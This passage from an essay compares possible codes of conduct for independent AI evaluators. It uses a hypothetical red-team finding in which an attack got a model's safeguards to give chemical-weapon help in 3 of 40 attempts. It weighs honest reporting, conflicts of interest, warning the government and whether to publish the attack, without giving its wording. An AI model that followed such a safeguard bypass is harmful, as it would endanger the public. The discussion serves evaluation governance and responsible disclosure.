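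The foundation's headline also has to be accurate. "Safeguards failed in 3 of 40 attacks" would be fair, but "New model teaches terrorists to make chemical weapons" would exaggerate the results, contrary to clause 3.1. The committee wanted statisticians to give funders "information or explanations rather than advocacy", so a foundation that campaigns on AI risk is no more entitled to a slanted summary than the developer is.

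The clauses conflict over whether to publish the attack itself. The International Statistical Institute warns in its background commentary that a single action often involves more than one principle, and publishing the attack involves at least three. Clauses 2.4 and 3.2 support openness about methods, while clause 1.1 supports guarding against misuse, so the evaluator has to choose.

The evaluator also has to decide when to publish. Clause 1.2 sets no deadline, and it is too late to negotiate a date in advance under clause 2.1.

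No clause covers early notice to a government. Clause 1.1 asks statisticians to consider the consequences of collecting and disseminating data, but not the consequences of keeping quiet.

Two conscientious evaluators could therefore act very differently. One might warn the institute on the second day and publish only a general description of the attack before the release. The other might tell only the developer and wait until after the release, so that the developer can repair the safeguards first. Both would have complied if they had thought carefully about their obligations.

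Suppose an association of evaluators created a disciplinary panel to enforce the Declaration. The panel could compare the report with the data to prove that an evaluator had signed the developer's sentence. The evaluator might reply that the sentence was true of the comparison with the old model, but that would not excuse leaving out the three failures, so a reprimand would be reasonable.

The panel could do little about the rest. An evaluator who kept quiet to please the developer could simply claim to have deliberated.

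### The case under strict rules

Now suppose that the association replaces the Declaration with three rules, also invented, that leave the evaluator no choice:

1. Report significant evidence of danger only if a statistical test finds the new model worse than the old one at the 5 per cent level. Otherwise report "no significant evidence".
2. Notify the government within 72 hours if the bottom of the 95 per cent interval is above 5 per cent. Otherwise keep the finding confidential until publication.
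3. Publish the results before the release, in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat the test.

These rules have advantages. Everyone knows on the first day what will happen. The evaluator can tell the developer that publication after the release is forbidden, and the developer can't get round this by arguing that the case is special. The foundation can't get its alarming headline either.

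Most of it is wrong. The first rule, which its drafters might have written to prevent alarmism, requires the evaluator to use the developer's misleading sentence.

The second rule forbids early notice, because the interval starts at 2.6 per cent. If 30 of 400 attempts had succeeded, the rate would still have been 7.5 per cent, but the interval would have started at about 5.3 per cent and the evaluator would have had to notify the government. A developer could therefore avoid notification by allowing less testing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that regulators accept "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. A small test should likewise not count in the developer's favour.

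Under the third rule, anyone who reads the report can use the attack. The code's drafters could add an exception for public safety, like the one in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter. But somebody would then have to decide what public safety requires, and the developer might argue that it requires removing the three failures from the report as well as the wording of the attack.

Better drafting would fix all three rules for this case, but rules written for failure rates would not fit the next test if it produced a score, a single alarming transcript or a disagreement between two chemists. People can also satisfy a rule without serving its purpose, as Bak-Coleman showed with the AEF-1 question about simultaneous employment.

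A panel could apply these rules very easily, since it would need only the data, the report and a few dates. But it would have to punish an evaluator who warned the government and withheld the attack, and clear one who wrote "no significant evidence" and published the attack in full. If the panel refused, it would be judging without stated criteria, and evaluators would lose the predictability that is the main reason for strict rules.

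### The case under a mixed code

A third code could fix a few duties and leave the other choices to the evaluator. The one below is a construction for this example, not an existing document. It has four fixed duties:

- **Honesty:** make no false or misleading statement, including in a summary or a headline that the evaluator approves.
- **Advance terms:** before testing starts, agree in writing who controls the text, when the results may come out and whom the evaluator may warn.
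- **Interests:** declare to readers any interest that could bias the work.
- **Warning:** warn the parties affected by a serious danger, or a public body that can act for them, in time to prevent harm.

For every other choice that matters, the evaluator must write down the reasons before acting, much as accountants do when something threatens their independence.

Some evaluators already accept fixed duties of this kind. Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses payment that depends on the outcome and work that would lead to its findings being misrepresented. It also takes anyone with a financial interest in the company being evaluated off the evaluation. Unlike METR, Apollo generally charges its clients a market rate. The mixed code would allow this but require the report to disclose the fee.

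The duty of honesty rules out the developer's wording. The evaluator could instead report that the attack produced dangerous help in 3 of 40 attempts, that the true rate is probably between 2.6 and 19.9 per cent, and that the test was too small to show whether the new model is worse than the old one. If the developer still disagrees, the evaluator can include the objection in the report. The Forum's letter asks companies to let evaluators explain how their conclusions differ from those of the companies' employees.

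The evaluator would also declare who paid for the work. Naming the funder may not be enough in the case of the foundation, which has no money at stake but may want the public to be alarmed. *Key Institutional Considerations* notes that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones. The evaluator could therefore also tell readers that the funder campaigns on AI risk.

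The evaluator warns the developer on the first day and hands over the full attack, because the developer can repair the safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests starting with a senior employee responsible for safety, then going to the board or another oversight body if the problem is serious or unresolved, and to the government in exceptional cases. Starting inside the company can work quickly. Anthropic fixed one fault in its monitoring less than 24 hours after METR found it.

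But a chemical weapon could hurt members of the public, and the evaluator can't warn them individually. The duty to warn therefore requires the evaluator to tell the government institute before the release. The evaluator can choose the day. Waiting three days for a repair would be easy to defend, but waiting until the evening before the release would leave the institute no time to act.

The team can use its remaining days to measure the failure rate more precisely or to test the repair. The French national AI evaluation institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out which decision the result will inform, according to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute. The developer has to decide whether to release the repaired model, so testing the repair is more useful.

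Suppose the attack then fails 40 times out of 40. The Wilson interval runs from zero to about 8.8 per cent, which still includes the original 7.5 per cent. The result is encouraging, but the evaluator can't honestly tell the institute that the problem is solved. The top of the interval would fall below 1 per cent only after about 380 consecutive failures.

**Publication.** The evaluator decides to publish on the day of release but leave out the wording of the attack, and records that this is because people deciding whether to use the model need only the result. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) made a similar choice about software flaws. It published anonymised outcomes and overall analyses but withheld the private targets, the instructions for exploiting the flaws and the raw records of the AI agents' work. As the paper acknowledges, this means other researchers can't fully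 rerun the study.

Another evaluator might wait two weeks after the release because the repair was unfinished and even a general description could help attackers. A panel should accept that delay if the evaluator recorded the reason at the time, but not if the only recorded reason was that the developer wanted good publicity for the launch.

The panel could use documents to prove breaches of most of the fixed duties. It could compare the report with the data, check the date of the warning and ask for the written agreement. An undeclared interest would be harder to find unless somebody complained. On the remaining choices, the panel could punish someone for a missing, invented or indefensible record, but not for choosing a different date or a little more secrecy than the panel would have.

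The evaluator in this case has already broken one duty, which was to settle the terms in advance, because the agreement doesn't cover the date of publication or the government. A panel could prove this quickly, even if the evaluator did everything else well. A published reprimand would probably be enough. The evaluator might reply that the developer had refused to discuss those terms and that the alternative was no test at all. This objection is serious because a code that makes evaluators refuse imperfect agreements could leave some models untested.

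The mixed code also depends on the words "misleading" and "serious", which people will interpret differently. Three correct answers about a chemical weapon are clearly serious, but one vague answer in 400 attempts might not be. A panel would have to work out the boundary over several cases. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other codes because the mixed code was written with this case in mind. The Declaration was written for statisticians in 1985, and the strict rules were written to show how rules can fail.

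### If the agreement forbids telling the government

In a variant of this case, the only change is that the access agreement bars the evaluator from telling any government about the findings. The last row of the table shows how each code deals with this ban.

| Decision | Declaration | Strict rules | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write "no significant evidence"? | No | Yes | No |
| Publish before or at release? | Open | Yes, before | Evaluator's choice, with reasons |
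| Publish the attack? | Open | Yes | Evaluator's choice, with reasons |
| Tell the government early? | Open | No | Yes |
| Tell it despite the ban? | Open, with more reason to keep quiet | No | Should not have signed; now a choice, with reasons |

Clause 2.4 of the Declaration protects information that a funder or employer supplies. The developer supplied the model, but the evaluator produced the finding, so the clause does not clearly cover the finding. The evaluator's promise gives them a stronger reason to keep quiet, but they could still choose to disclose the finding, and a panel could not punish either choice.

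Nothing changes under the strict rules, because the second rule already required silence. But with 5 failures in 40, the interval would start at about 5.5 per cent. The evaluator would then have to notify the government under the rule and keep quiet under the contract, and the rules don't specify which duty takes priority.

The ban exposes a gap in the mixed code. The duty on advance terms requires the parties to agree in writing whom the evaluator may warn. They have done so, but the term they agreed to prevents a warning. The code therefore needs one more sentence forbidding evaluators to sign such a term. A panel could then punish an evaluator for signing, on the evidence of the contract alone, without deciding whether the evaluator should later have broken it.

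*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that agreements make exceptions to confidentiality so that individual evaluators can report serious safety risks to the authorities. It admits that the limits of such reporting may be hard to define, as may a formal route to the government while assessments are voluntary. An evaluators' association would have more power to bargain for these exceptions than one evaluator, because a developer could not simply hire another member who was willing to sign without them.

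None of this helps an evaluator who has already signed and has ten days left. The evaluator can take the finding to the developer's board, ask the developer either to waive the ban or to tell the institute itself, and ask a lawyer whether whistleblower law covers the report. A right to describe the restrictions publicly would also help. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain the conditions and limitations of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". An evaluator with this right could announce that the agreement barred it from informing any government. Officials would then know to ask the developer, though an announcement on the day of release might come too late.

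If all of this fails, the evaluator has to choose between breaking a promise and not warning the government. A warning might prevent a terrible crime, but it could also lead to evaluators losing the access they need to find the next dangerous flaw. Under the mixed code, the evaluator would decide and record the reasons, and a panel should accept either decision if the reasons are good. The developer could still sue an evaluator who warned the government.
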